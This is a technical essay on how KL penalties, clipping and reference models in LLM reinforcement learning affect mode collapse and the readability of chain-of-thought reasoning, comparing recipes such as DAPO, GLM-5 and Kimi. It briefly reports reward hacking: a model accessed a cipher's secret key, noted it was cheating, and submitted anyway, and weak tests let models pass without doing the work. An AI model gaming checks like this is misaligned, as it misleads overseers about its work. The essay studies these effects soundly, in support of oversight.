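GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself partly causes mode collapse, because at common settings the ideal policy is already concentrated. If all correct responses earn the same reward, the ideal policy keeps the reference's preferences among them, however lopsided, and lowering β does not increase the rarer solutions' share. If rewards differ even slightly, the exponential magnifies the difference. The paper gives 0.001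 as an example of a β so low that the ideal policy effectively produces a single solution.

That second effect matters for readable reasoning. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, β was 0.001 and the reward included the share of words in the target language. Two correct chains of thought with shares of 1.00 and 0.99 would differ in reward by 0.01, and the ideal policy would multiply the reference model's odds in favour of the first by e^10, or about 22,000, compared with 1.28 at β = 0.04. With β as low as 0.001, even a tiny explicit reward for one language can in theory override most of the reference model's tendencies.

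*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because the ideal policy gives a probability above zero to every response that was possible under the reference. The mathematics is right, but a probability above zero can still be far too small for the response ever to appear. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reward term, which the penalty only counteracts, and only with careful tuning. Dymetman's analysis is compatible with that, because the penalty counteracts the reward term less when β is smaller.

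The remedies would have mixed effects on legibility. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference, until all good responses are about equally likely in the ideal policy. This helps when the rare responses are alternative proofs, but it also makes garbled English more common when they are correct solutions written that way. Someone who wants many different solutions doesn't want the reference's preferences to persist, but someone relying on the penalty for readable text does.

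### Reverse, forward, and what GRPO computes

The objective uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over text that the policy writes. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models and averages over text that the reference writes. For the odd token and its ordinary alternative, the reverse divergence is 3.1 nats and the forward divergence is 0.69. If the odd token were a thousand times rarer under the reference, the reverse divergence would rise to 6.6 nats, while the forward divergence would stay at 0.69. Forward KL increases when the policy gives the ordinary token less probability, but it hardly depends on how strange the replacement is, so reverse KL is the better choice for discouraging strange language.

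Training software has three common ways to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. With δ as the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are:

- k1 = −ln δ, the plain log-ratio
- k2 = ½(ln δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

Averaged over the policy's own samples, k1 and k3 both equal the reverse KL divergence. A single k1 value can be negative, as with the ordinary token above, but k3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. *DeepSeekMath* uses k3 in GRPO for these reasons.

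The KL penalty changes the policy through the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the model's weights. The gradient depends on whether the software puts the KL estimator in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. When the estimator is subtracted from the reward, training makes responses with high penalties less likely. Putting it in the loss instead makes training adjust the weights so that the estimator itself gets smaller on the sampled tokens.

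*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares these options by the factor each applies when pushing down a sampled token's log-probability. The results below are for the odd token.

| Estimator and placement | Value of the estimator | Strength of the push | Average effect over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 6.9 | 6.9 | Reduces reverse KL |
| k2 in the loss | 23.9 | 6.9 | Reduces reverse KL |
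| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 5.9 | 1.0 | Reduces forward KL at each token |
| k1 in the loss | 6.9 | 1.0 | None |

Although k1, in the last row, estimates the right quantity, minimising it directly produces only noise. k1 is the policy's log-probability minus the reference's, and the reference's part doesn't depend on the policy's weights. Minimising k1 therefore pushes down every sampled token's log-probability with the same strength, whatever probability the reference gives it. These pushes cancel on average because the policy samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

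GRPO's version does pull towards the reference, but with a strength of 1 − δ, which can never exceed 1. If the odd token were a million times rarer under the reference than it already is, the push from k1 in the reward would grow from 6.9 to 20.7, while GRPO's would stay at about 1. At β = 0.001, GRPO's push is about 0.001, against the advantage of 0.58 that every token of response C received. The penalty of 0.007 computed earlier was already small, and GRPO's actual gradient is even weaker on the tokens that matter most for legibility.

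Vojnovic and Yun had reached the same conclusion about the direction of GRPO's penalty, though they call it reverse KL, a name usually given to the opposite direction. Their analysis treats a whole response as a single choice. Under that simplification, the exponential formula no longer applies, but GRPO still multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the response's expected advantage. Equally rewarded responses would therefore keep their relative odds from the reference model, as they do in the ideal policy.

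The placement of the KL penalty also changes which tokens it discourages. When the penalty is in the reward, divergence across a whole response can count against the early choice that led to it, whereas a penalty in the loss applies to each token only for its own divergence. If a policy begins using a private code with a fairly ordinary word and the next fifty tokens are strange, only a penalty in the reward discourages the word that started it.

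Liu and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with β at 0.5, far above the usual range. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty. Using k2 in the loss instead of k3 kept the policy closer to the reference and made rewards and response lengths less erratic.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports experiments with two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at several settings, so the noise can be harmful. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every setting. This may be because k3 is large and positive when the policy samples a token that it uses less than the reference does, so the penalty makes that token even rarer.

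In the same experiments, GRPO's k3 in the loss trained stably, but k1 in the reward produced more accurate models. At β = 0.05, switching to k1 in the reward improved Qwen's accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. Llama gained more on mathematics. Raising β lowered accuracy with either method. The experiments didn't measure readability, so it is an inference that the stronger gradient would also keep reasoning more readable.

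Another error arises when the policy has changed since it generated the samples. The training software then has to reweight the estimates by how much more or less likely each token has become. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO's KL term lacks the correct weighting. Their algorithm corrects the weighting, changes the clipping and updates the reference during training. It beat DAPO by up to six percentage points on AIME problems, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrected KL term.

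*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity to reverse KL and proposes replacing it with divergences that require the policy to cover everything the reference does. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that adding forward KL to a reward does not necessarily produce such coverage, since the optimal policy for that objective can also be concentrated on a few outputs. Coverage also doesn't guarantee legibility, because a policy can cover the reference's ordinary sentences and still put some probability on text the reference would never write.

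### Which model serves as the reference

A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a particular reference model, so the choice of reference determines what counts as drift. A pretrained reference gives some probability to much of the broad range of text it learned from, including untidy and multilingual writing. R1-Zero's first reference was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained on mostly Chinese and English web pages and books. The R1 supplement suggests that this mixture may explain R1-Zero's language mixing. If the base model already switched between the two languages fairly readily, the penalty for switching would have been small.

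An instruction-tuned reference has also trained on example responses to users' requests, so it tends to write in a narrower and tidier style. Before the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. A reference taken from that point gives a more useful definition of readable reasoning, but the KL penalty may then discourage useful new habits. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common as the model began to reconsider its steps. With a reference that rarely wrote "wait", the penalty would have discouraged each use, just as it would discourage a new habit of writing nonsense.

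Developers must also decide whether to freeze the reference. Guo and colleagues refreshed R1-Zero's reference every 400 steps, which divided its training into 26 stretches, each with its own reference. They used the same interval in R1's first stage.

In the idealised theory, refreshing the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each stretch of training between refreshes multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), so 26 stretches multiply it by exp(26 × reward/β), the same factor as training against a single frozen reference with β at 0.00004. Correct responses would still keep their original odds relative to one another, because every stretch preserves them. Problems arise when real training departs from this ideal, because after each refresh the penalty no longer discourages oddities the policy has already picked up.

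Suppose a strange token starts with a probability of one in a million, and its log-probability rises by 0.5 nats in each stretch between reference refreshes. After 26 stretches, its log-probability has risen by 13 nats. This multiplies its probability by about 440,000, to 0.44, yet the log-ratio in the penalty never exceeds 0.5 nats. A refreshed reference therefore limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far it can end up from the original model.

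With a frozen reference, the KL penalty would have counted all 13 nats, but at β = 0.001 it would have been only 0.013, so freezing the reference alone might not have kept R1-Zero's reasoning readable. An effective penalty probably needs both a fixed reference and a larger coefficient, which together would have restricted the exploration DeepSeek wanted. Other recipes, such as ProRL, also reset the reference.

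### Clipping and adaptive coefficients

Unlike the KL penalty, PPO-style clipping measures change from the policy that generated the current batch of samples, not from the reference model. The objective stops increasing once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion ε in the direction the advantage favours. With ε at 0.2, a typical value, the limit for an increase is 1.2 times the old probability. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit is then measured from the new probability. A token could go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 in 35 batches without ever exceeding the limit.

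DeepSeek set a much looser limit in R1's first stage, where ε was 10. A token stopped earning credit only when it reached 11 times its old probability, so three batches would be enough for the same rise. Guo and colleagues explain that a lower ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one risks instability. Each batch of samples was used for 16 updates, and each reference model for 400. Clipping therefore guards against sudden jumps but doesn't ensure that the text still resembles that of the model training began with.

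Developers who want to limit total drift can control it directly. As Lambert recounts, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence and let β adjust itself:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The formula caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. About 35 such adjustments in a row would double β. When the divergence is below the target, β shrinks and the policy can move further from the reference. Runs with different random seeds end up at similar distances from the reference, which makes them easier to compare.

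With a frozen reference, such a controller regulates the total distance, which neither clipping nor a refreshed reference does, but it doesn't control how the policy distributes that distance across tokens. A target of 10 nats leaves room for the 6.9 that the hard problem requires and about 3 for anything else, but a policy could also use most of the 10 on a few strange tokens and solve the problem less often. Choosing the target also takes care, because the necessary ln(1/p) differs from problem to problem and any incidental drift grows with the length of the reasoning. Lambert reports that developers who still use the penalty now mostly set a small, fixed β instead of an adaptive one.

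## Why many training recipes dropped the penalty

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a modified form of GRPO with no KL term. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released it in March 2025, with their code and data. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) justifies removing the penalty in one short paragraph.

### DAPO's argument

"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" drops the KL penalty. The paper argues that training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but that a model learning to reason at length can end up far from where it started. It concludes that "this restriction is not necessary".

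The observation is sound, because a model can't change as much as DAPO's did while its distribution over texts stays the same. Training raised the pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, from nearly 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME. Early in training, the model almost never went back to check its own steps, but later it did so regularly.

The conclusion follows only if the divergence is useful or harmless, a premise the paper doesn't supply. The KL penalty is meant to prevent large divergence, so the fact that a model diverges a lot without it doesn't show whether the model needed it.

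The divergence necessary to solve a problem can be far smaller than the total over a long response. If the initial model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a policy that always solves it needs a divergence of only 6.9 nats. DAPO allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and over that length an average drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 205 nats. Much of the extra divergence may still be useful, since real training can't find the ideal policy and habits such as checking one's work help in practice. But the total doesn't show how much comes from better checking and how much from stranger English.

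A more charitable explanation is that the penalty suits preference training better than reasoning training. A model about to learn from human preferences already behaves roughly as its developers want, so staying close to it is part of the goal. But a pretrained model doesn't yet reason well at length, so staying close to its way of solving problems would defeat the purpose of training it to reason. This is a good reason to let the problem-solving change, but a much weaker one to let the language change, because the pretrained model could already write readable sentences.

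### What DAPO tested

The DAPO paper's results table starts with plain GRPO, which scores 30% on the 2024 AIME, and adds DAPO's techniques one at a time. Ignoring responses that hit the length limit raises the score to 36%, a higher upper clipping limit to 38%, a gradual penalty for very long responses to 41%, and a change in how the loss averages over tokens to 42%. Dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, raises it to 50%. No row isolates the removal of the KL penalty, and the paper doesn't specify whether the GRPO baseline had one, so the 20-point gain isn't evidence that dropping the penalty helped.

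Some of these techniques also affect how freely the language can drift. DAPO raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 because the usual limit makes it hard for rare tokens to become common. With the higher limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128 before clipping stops it, rather than 0.012. A rise from 0.001 to 0.5 could take 26 batches instead of 35. The researchers wanted to help rare tokens that open up new lines of reasoning, but the higher limit also lets rare tokens that are merely odd rise just as fast.

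DAPO's dynamic sampling would matter if a developer put the penalty back, because it discards the groups in which the penalty would act alone and pull the policy back towards the reference.

The paper does address gibberish, although not through a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. They traced this partly to GRPO's averaging, which gives each response equal weight regardless of length, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. DAPO gives every token equal weight instead, so when a long response is wrong, training pushes harder against each of its tokens, relative to those in shorter responses, than it would under GRPO.

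Averaging over tokens corrects a bias in the training signal, but the signal still depends only on the answer. If the long response contains gibberish but ends in the right answer, DAPO also reinforces the gibberish more strongly. The DAPO paper reports a more stable run, healthier growth in response length, and the one-point gain in accuracy.

The length penalty applies only to extremely long responses. It starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. This discourages endless loops but doesn't penalize shorter responses, however badly written.

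The researchers judged the run by accuracy, reward, response length, entropy and the average probability of the tokens the model chose, none of which measures readability. Entropy comes closest, since the researchers associate very high entropy with gibberish, but they also found that a slow rise in entropy helped performance. The two responses they print are in understandable English, so the trained model could write readably, but two examples don't show how often it did.

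In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models with two different clipping ranges, one of them DAPO's. Reward and response length were similar in both settings, but entropy followed very different paths. Two runs can therefore look alike on the measures developers care about most and still differ in how varied their text is.

### Cost, speed and the checker

*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the decision to drop the KL penalty spread. The team, at Tencent, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to write responses of up to 128,000 tokens. They removed the KL term "following DAPO" and gave no further argument. But they started from a more skilled model than DAPO did, one that scored 70.9% on the 2025 AIME before this training and 85.1% after. If a model already solves a problem 70.9% of the time, making it succeed every time requires a divergence of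 only 0.34 nats, so DAPO's point about moving far from an unskilled starting model applies much less here.

Other recipes from 2025 dropped the penalty for more practical reasons. The paper behind Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes biases from GRPO's averaging, argues that training with a rule-based checker removes the concern that the model will drift toward text that a learned reward model misjudges. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation. A reference copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the software has to run it over every sampled response.

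Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) makes a similar point about compute, and adds that the policy moves far from the reference in GRPO even with the penalty. This is a better argument than DAPO's because it addresses the penalty itself, holding that at the usual strength it does too little to justify the compute. The small β values and weak gradients described in the previous section make that plausible. But if the developer wants what the penalty protects, it is equally an argument for a stronger penalty. Mistral did want one part of readability, and separately rewarded the model for keeping to the user's language.

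Open-Reasoner-Zero tested the KL term in the reward, in the loss and not at all, and got the best benchmark results and growth in response length without it. Skywork-OR1 found that in a later stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference and accuracy stopped improving. These experiments are better evidence that the penalty can slow learning than DAPO's paragraph is. But they evaluate the penalty by its effect on scores, so a penalty that kept the text readable but reduced accuracy somewhat would look like a failure.

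### Recipes that kept it

NVIDIA's ProRL, also from 2025, kept the penalty through more than 2,000 steps of training. Its developers pointed out that most recipes without the penalty start from a pretrained model. They started from a small model that had already learned to write coherent reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so they had more reason to keep the trained model close to its starting point. They reported that the penalty helped keep training stable and the model's outputs diverse.

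Over a long run, the KL term can grow until it dominates the loss and the policy stops improving. To prevent this, ProRL periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser, the component that turns gradients into weight changes. This lets the policy keep learning, but it has the same drawback for language as R1-Zero's refreshed reference. ProRL used the penalty for stability and continued exploration, so its success doesn't show that the penalty kept the reasoning readable.

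DeepSeek took a middle course with DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. Its report corrects GRPO's KL estimator for samples from a slightly older policy. It also notes that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. Most of the early recipes used mathematics to make their case for dropping the penalty, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of task.

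The penalty's usefulness also depends on how the samples are produced. Many systems now train asynchronously, updating the policy while other machines are still generating responses with older versions of it. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that a KL penalty can stabilise training in this setting, in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model on general reasoning.

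### Agents and a different kind of drift

By 2026, developers were training many models as agents, which use tools over many turns to complete a task. Lambert argues that this has changed the purpose of regularisation. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the gap widens when tasks are long and training is asynchronous. Developers therefore worry more about how far the policy has moved from the model that generated the current samples than about how far it has moved from its initial model.

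The clearest account of the trade-off comes from *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project that Lambert worked on. The team trained small models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, and the reward often fell sharply after 300 steps. The instability grew worse after ten turns and didn't appear in early tests with fewer than five turns. A small KL penalty made the drops less severe but lowered the overall reward, so the team set β to zero. They give no figures for the comparison.

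A lower reward may not mean a less capable model. The researchers used an AI judge to audit the 14,601 tasks in their original dataset, and it marked 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as leaking the answer. They repaired most of these tasks for a later version of the dataset, but the KL comparison comes from the first version of the paper, which used the unrepaired set. Some of the extra reward without the penalty could therefore have come from passing weak tests without doing the work, though the paper doesn't test this. The audit does weaken the claim that a model has nothing to exploit when a program checks the result. That claim is much safer when the result is a number such as 102 than when it is an elaborate job on a computer.

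Ivison and colleagues used a method called DPPO in place of a KL penalty. DPPO drops a token from the update when the training model and the model that sampled the token assign it probabilities that are too far apart. Ivison and colleagues set the limit at a difference of 0.1, whereas PPO's clipping limits the ratio of the two probabilities. A limit on the difference is loose for rare tokens. A token's probability could rise from 0.001 to 0.1 in a single batch, a hundredfold increase, without crossing the limit. It could reach 0.5 in as few as five batches if the learning rate allowed. DPPO guards against numerical problems, but it would do little to stop a strange word from becoming common.

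Ivison and colleagues didn't measure readability, but they read some of the reasoning while looking for cheating and found two clear cases. In one, the task was to break a cipher, and the model imported the secret key from the program instead. It wrote that its solution "cheats by accessing feal_key directly" and that it needed to fix this, then submitted it anyway. In both cases the reasoning was clear enough for the researchers to see what had happened. The model had trained for at most 500 steps without a penalty, starting from a model that already wrote fluent reasoning, so these two cases are weak evidence about longer runs.

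*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, briefly explains that the KL term was removed "to accelerate RL improvement". The model's reasoning stage uses GRPO with a filter that ignores a token if the probabilities assigned to it by the training and sampling software differ by more than a factor of two.

But something very like the penalty returns at the end. Training in stages had eroded some of GLM-5's earlier skills, so the developers added a final stage called on-policy distillation. The model writes responses, and an earlier checkpoint serves as a teacher. Each token's advantage is

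$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

This is the KL penalty's log-ratio with its sign reversed, the teacher as the reference model, and no reward for correct answers. The odd token from the previous section would then get an advantage of −6.9, a far stronger push than GRPO's penalty gives it.

What distillation protects depends on the teacher. For prompts from the reasoning stage, the teacher is that stage's final checkpoint, which the developers trained without a KL penalty. If its language had become strange, distillation would preserve that. In another stage, the developers tried to reduce awkward language and used human-written responses as examples of style. They say these changes improved the model's responses to users, and don't mention its reasoning.

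### Does Kimi use a KL penalty?

Accounts differ on whether the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are trained with a KL penalty. Lambert states that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists Kimi and DeepSeek among the developers that include a reverse-KL-style penalty or an equivalent per-token term.

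Moonshot's own *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) largely resolves this for K2. For each problem, the previous version of the policy, π_old, writes K responses, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(y_i) - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here r̄ is the average reward of the K responses, and τ is a positive number that controls how far the policy moves. The loss is small when each response's log-ratio is close to (r − r̄)/τ. For the four responses to 17 × 6, the average reward is 0.75. If τ is 1, the loss is small when the probability of each correct response is multiplied by about e^0.25, or 1.28, and that of the wrong one by about e^−0.75, or 0.47. A larger τ brings both factors closer to 1.

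The policy can't always hit these targets exactly, because its probabilities have to sum to 1. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when τ is large, the best policy under this loss is still close to the one obtained by multiplying each response's probability under π_old by exp(reward/τ) and rescaling. The ideal policy for training with a KL penalty has the same form, but with the reference model in place of π_old.

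Lambert is right that K2 has no fixed reference, and UK AISI are right that it has a term similar to reverse KL. The missing fixed reference matters more for readability. Responses A, B and C all have the same target, although two are in plain sentences and one is in fragments. Like a reference that developers refresh every round, the KL-like term limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it can drift overall.

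During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also trained K2 to imitate a set of hand-selected, high-quality samples. Moonshot said this was meant to prevent forgetting and avoid overfitting to the training tasks, but imitating well-written text may also keep a model's language ordinary, at least on similar prompts. However, Moonshot also penalised responses that exceeded a token budget, which could encourage terse writing.

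Lambert's account is the source for the claim that *Kimi K3* (2026), a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, was trained without a KL penalty. Lambert adds that Kimi's training now ignores tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval, which again limits drift from the sampling model.

The table lists what these teams used to limit drift during the main reinforcement learning stage and the main results they judged it by.

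| Recipe | Limit on drift | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Clipping | Accuracy, reward, length, entropy |
| *UloRL* | No KL term | Accuracy, entropy, training speed |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Log-ratio to the previous policy | Benchmark scores |
| *GLM-5* | Clipping and a filter for mismatched tokens | Gains in mathematics, science, code and tool use |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPPO's limit on probability differences | Training reward, terminal tasks, length |

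None of these results would reveal a change from plain sentences to fragments unless it also affected the score, the length or the entropy.

UK AISI note that the training details of proprietary frontier models aren't public. Earlier published work on training with human or AI feedback did use a KL penalty, but that doesn't show what companies do now. The trend away from the penalty is therefore established only for developers who publish their recipes, and the developers of the most capable models may or may not follow it.

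### Does reinforcement learning stay close anyway?

Another argument for dropping the penalty is that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point even without it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call this tendency RL's razor in a 2026 paper of that name. They argue that, among the many policies that might solve a new task, training on a model's own samples favours those closest to the original model in KL divergence.

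The filtered model from the previous section suggests why many recipes dropped the penalty. A model that learned perfectly from its own correct responses would become the filtered model, which has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the reference of any policy that always succeeds. Supervised fine-tuning on someone else's solutions doesn't tend to keep the model close to the reference, because those solutions may be far from anything the model would have written.

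According to Lambert's summary, the researchers compared how much models forgot of their earlier abilities after learning a new task. Divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Models trained with reinforcement learning diverged less and forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning that performed equally well on the new task. Training on the model's own samples fully explained the difference. Reinforcement learning also differs in making wrong responses less likely, but this had no noticeable effect.

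Lambert also cites a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained models to follow directions such as north and east, then tested them on left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning preserves useful abilities, although the experiment didn't measure drift in language.

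DAPO's argument for dropping the penalty is that the model has to move far from its start, whereas the argument from RL's razor is that it stays close. Both can be true, because RL's razor is a comparison of reinforcement learning with other ways of learning the same task, and the divergence can be smaller than theirs but still large. Lambert shows a run without a penalty in which a 7-billion-parameter model's divergence from its starting point rose and then fluctuated as its reward climbed. Lambert considers this healthy, but the divergence did not settle at a low level by itself.

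Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor is the forward KL divergence, which averages over what the original model would write. That suits a study of forgetting, since it rises when the trained model becomes less likely to respond as the original did. But it detects strange language poorly because, as in the odd-token example, it hardly depends on how strange the replacement is.

The razor, on-policy training's tendency to stay close to the starting model, can't be relied on to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on its own samples, with a small KL penalty toward a reference model that it refreshed during training, and R1-Zero's reasoning still became hard to read. Asynchronous training may weaken this tendency further because the samples come from older versions of the policy. A model's written reasoning can also get worse while the model keeps every skill that a test of forgetting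 covers.

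## What happened to readability with and without the penalty

One could test the penalty's effect on readability by training the same model on final answers with and without the KL term, then comparing how easily readers follow the reasoning. One published experiment comes close, but its model wrote single sentences and no reasoning. Less direct evidence comes from a model that became hard to read despite a weak penalty, small models that nobody trained both ways, and commercial models whose makers don't publish their training objectives.

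### Switching the penalty on and off

In the closest test, Clark and colleagues taught a model to drop the optional word "that". They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and gave it events written as labelled parts, such as who mailed what to whom. The model had to express each event in one English sentence, and a program checked that every phrase was present and in its proper role. A correct sentence earned a reward of 1, minus a length penalty of λ per token. The researchers tried four values of λ (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) with β at either 0 or 0.04, and ran each combination with three random seeds, for 24 runs in total.

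Training covered four pairs of constructions. In three of them, one version is a token shorter than the other, as in "the book the professor wrote" versus "the book that the professor wrote". The fourth pair, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", was a control because both versions are the same length.

Without the KL penalty, every length penalty led the model to drop "that" over 98% of the time in all three seeds. With it, the model dropped "that" gradually more often as the length penalty λ increased, as the formula for the ideal policy predicts. Two correct sentences that differ by one token differ in reward by λ, so the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the shorter one by e^(λ/β). With β at 0.04, that factor is 1.28, 2.1 or 12 for the three positive values of λ. A reference model that drops "that" half the time would become a policy that drops it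 56%, 68% or 92% of the time. The researchers put GRPO's usual k3 estimator in the loss, so their runs need not match these figures exactly.

At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, even the smallest of these length penalties would in theory override the reference model's preference, as would a tiny language reward. The experiment is evidence about the effect of a KL penalty of 0.04, but not of the much weaker ones used in several reasoning recipes.

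The runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty are the most relevant to drift. The reward favoured neither version, yet the share of short forms ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. This fits the earlier account of how training can entrench one way of writing by chance.

Models that had learned to drop "that" after "knew" also dropped it after "sure" and "so", though they had not been trained on those cases. In tests of four unrelated choices, only the one between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted toward the shorter version as λ rose, and only without the KL penalty.

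Clark and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a step that would have magnified the length penalty. Suppose all 16 sentences in a group are correct and half of them omit "that", with λ at 0.01. The rewards differ by 0.01, so the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1, as large as the advantages in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong. In recipes that keep this division, a slight length penalty could strongly affect wording once the model gets nearly everything right.

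The experiment is limited as evidence about reasoning because the model wrote one sentence of at most 64 tokens, with no chain of thought, and a sentence without "that" is still easy to read. It does establish that a moderate KL penalty can keep a model's wording close to the reference model's when the reward depends on wording only slightly or not at all. The penalty made each training step take about 12% longer.

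Other experiments varied the penalty but measured the length of responses rather than their readability. In a translation experiment, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that responses tended to get longer during training without the penalty, but most of the gain in translation quality came before that growth and didn't depend on it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied tasks such as proofs, where no program can check the result and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to a known good answer. Chains of thought tended to shrink during this training, and a larger KL coefficient helped keep them from becoming trivially short. This helps oversight by leaving some reasoning for a reader to follow, but it is a different benefit from keeping the language ordinary.

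Two further tests concern collapse. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on questions about space and distance easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. That is a tenth of R1-Zero's value, so even a coefficient this small can affect a run. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty without checking their answers, and a β of 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither result measures how readable the reasoning was.

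### R1-Zero and the language reward

A weak KL penalty toward a refreshed reference model was not enough to keep R1-Zero's reasoning readable. The reasoning still switched between languages, mainly English and Chinese. It might have been even harder to read without the penalty, but DeepSeek didn't report a matching run without it.

If bilingual pretraining data caused the mixing, as DeepSeek suggested, a stronger penalty toward the base model would have preserved part of it.

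Guo and colleagues tested R1's reward for words in the target language on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. The reward prevented this decline, leaving mathematics scores about the same but lowering coding scores slightly. The researchers accepted the loss because people found the output easier to read.

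It's hard to say how much of R1's improvement over R1-Zero came from this reward, because R1 also began with fine-tuning on readable demonstrations. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that supervised learning before outcome training can itself make reasoning easier for an outside reader to verify. Even with the reward, R1 still mixed languages in its reasoning, as Wang and colleagues found in 2025. They also found that, on questions in languages other than English and Chinese, smaller models trained to imitate R1 mixed languages more than the models they were built from. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore pass a drifted style on to models that did not drift on their own.

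### When reasoning switches to English

Later experiments track the language of the reasoning step by step. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used GRPO to train small models on grade-school word problems translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. The reward depended only on the answer. In many runs, the reasoning switched to English while accuracy rose, which the paper calls cross-lingual collapse.

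The clearest example is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on Ukrainian problems. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while Ukrainian fell to 0.3% of the words in its reasoning and English rose to 96.8%. Most of the switch happened between steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. The model occasionally answered a Ukrainian question in English and was more often right when it did. GRPO reinforced those responses, so the model answered in English more often.

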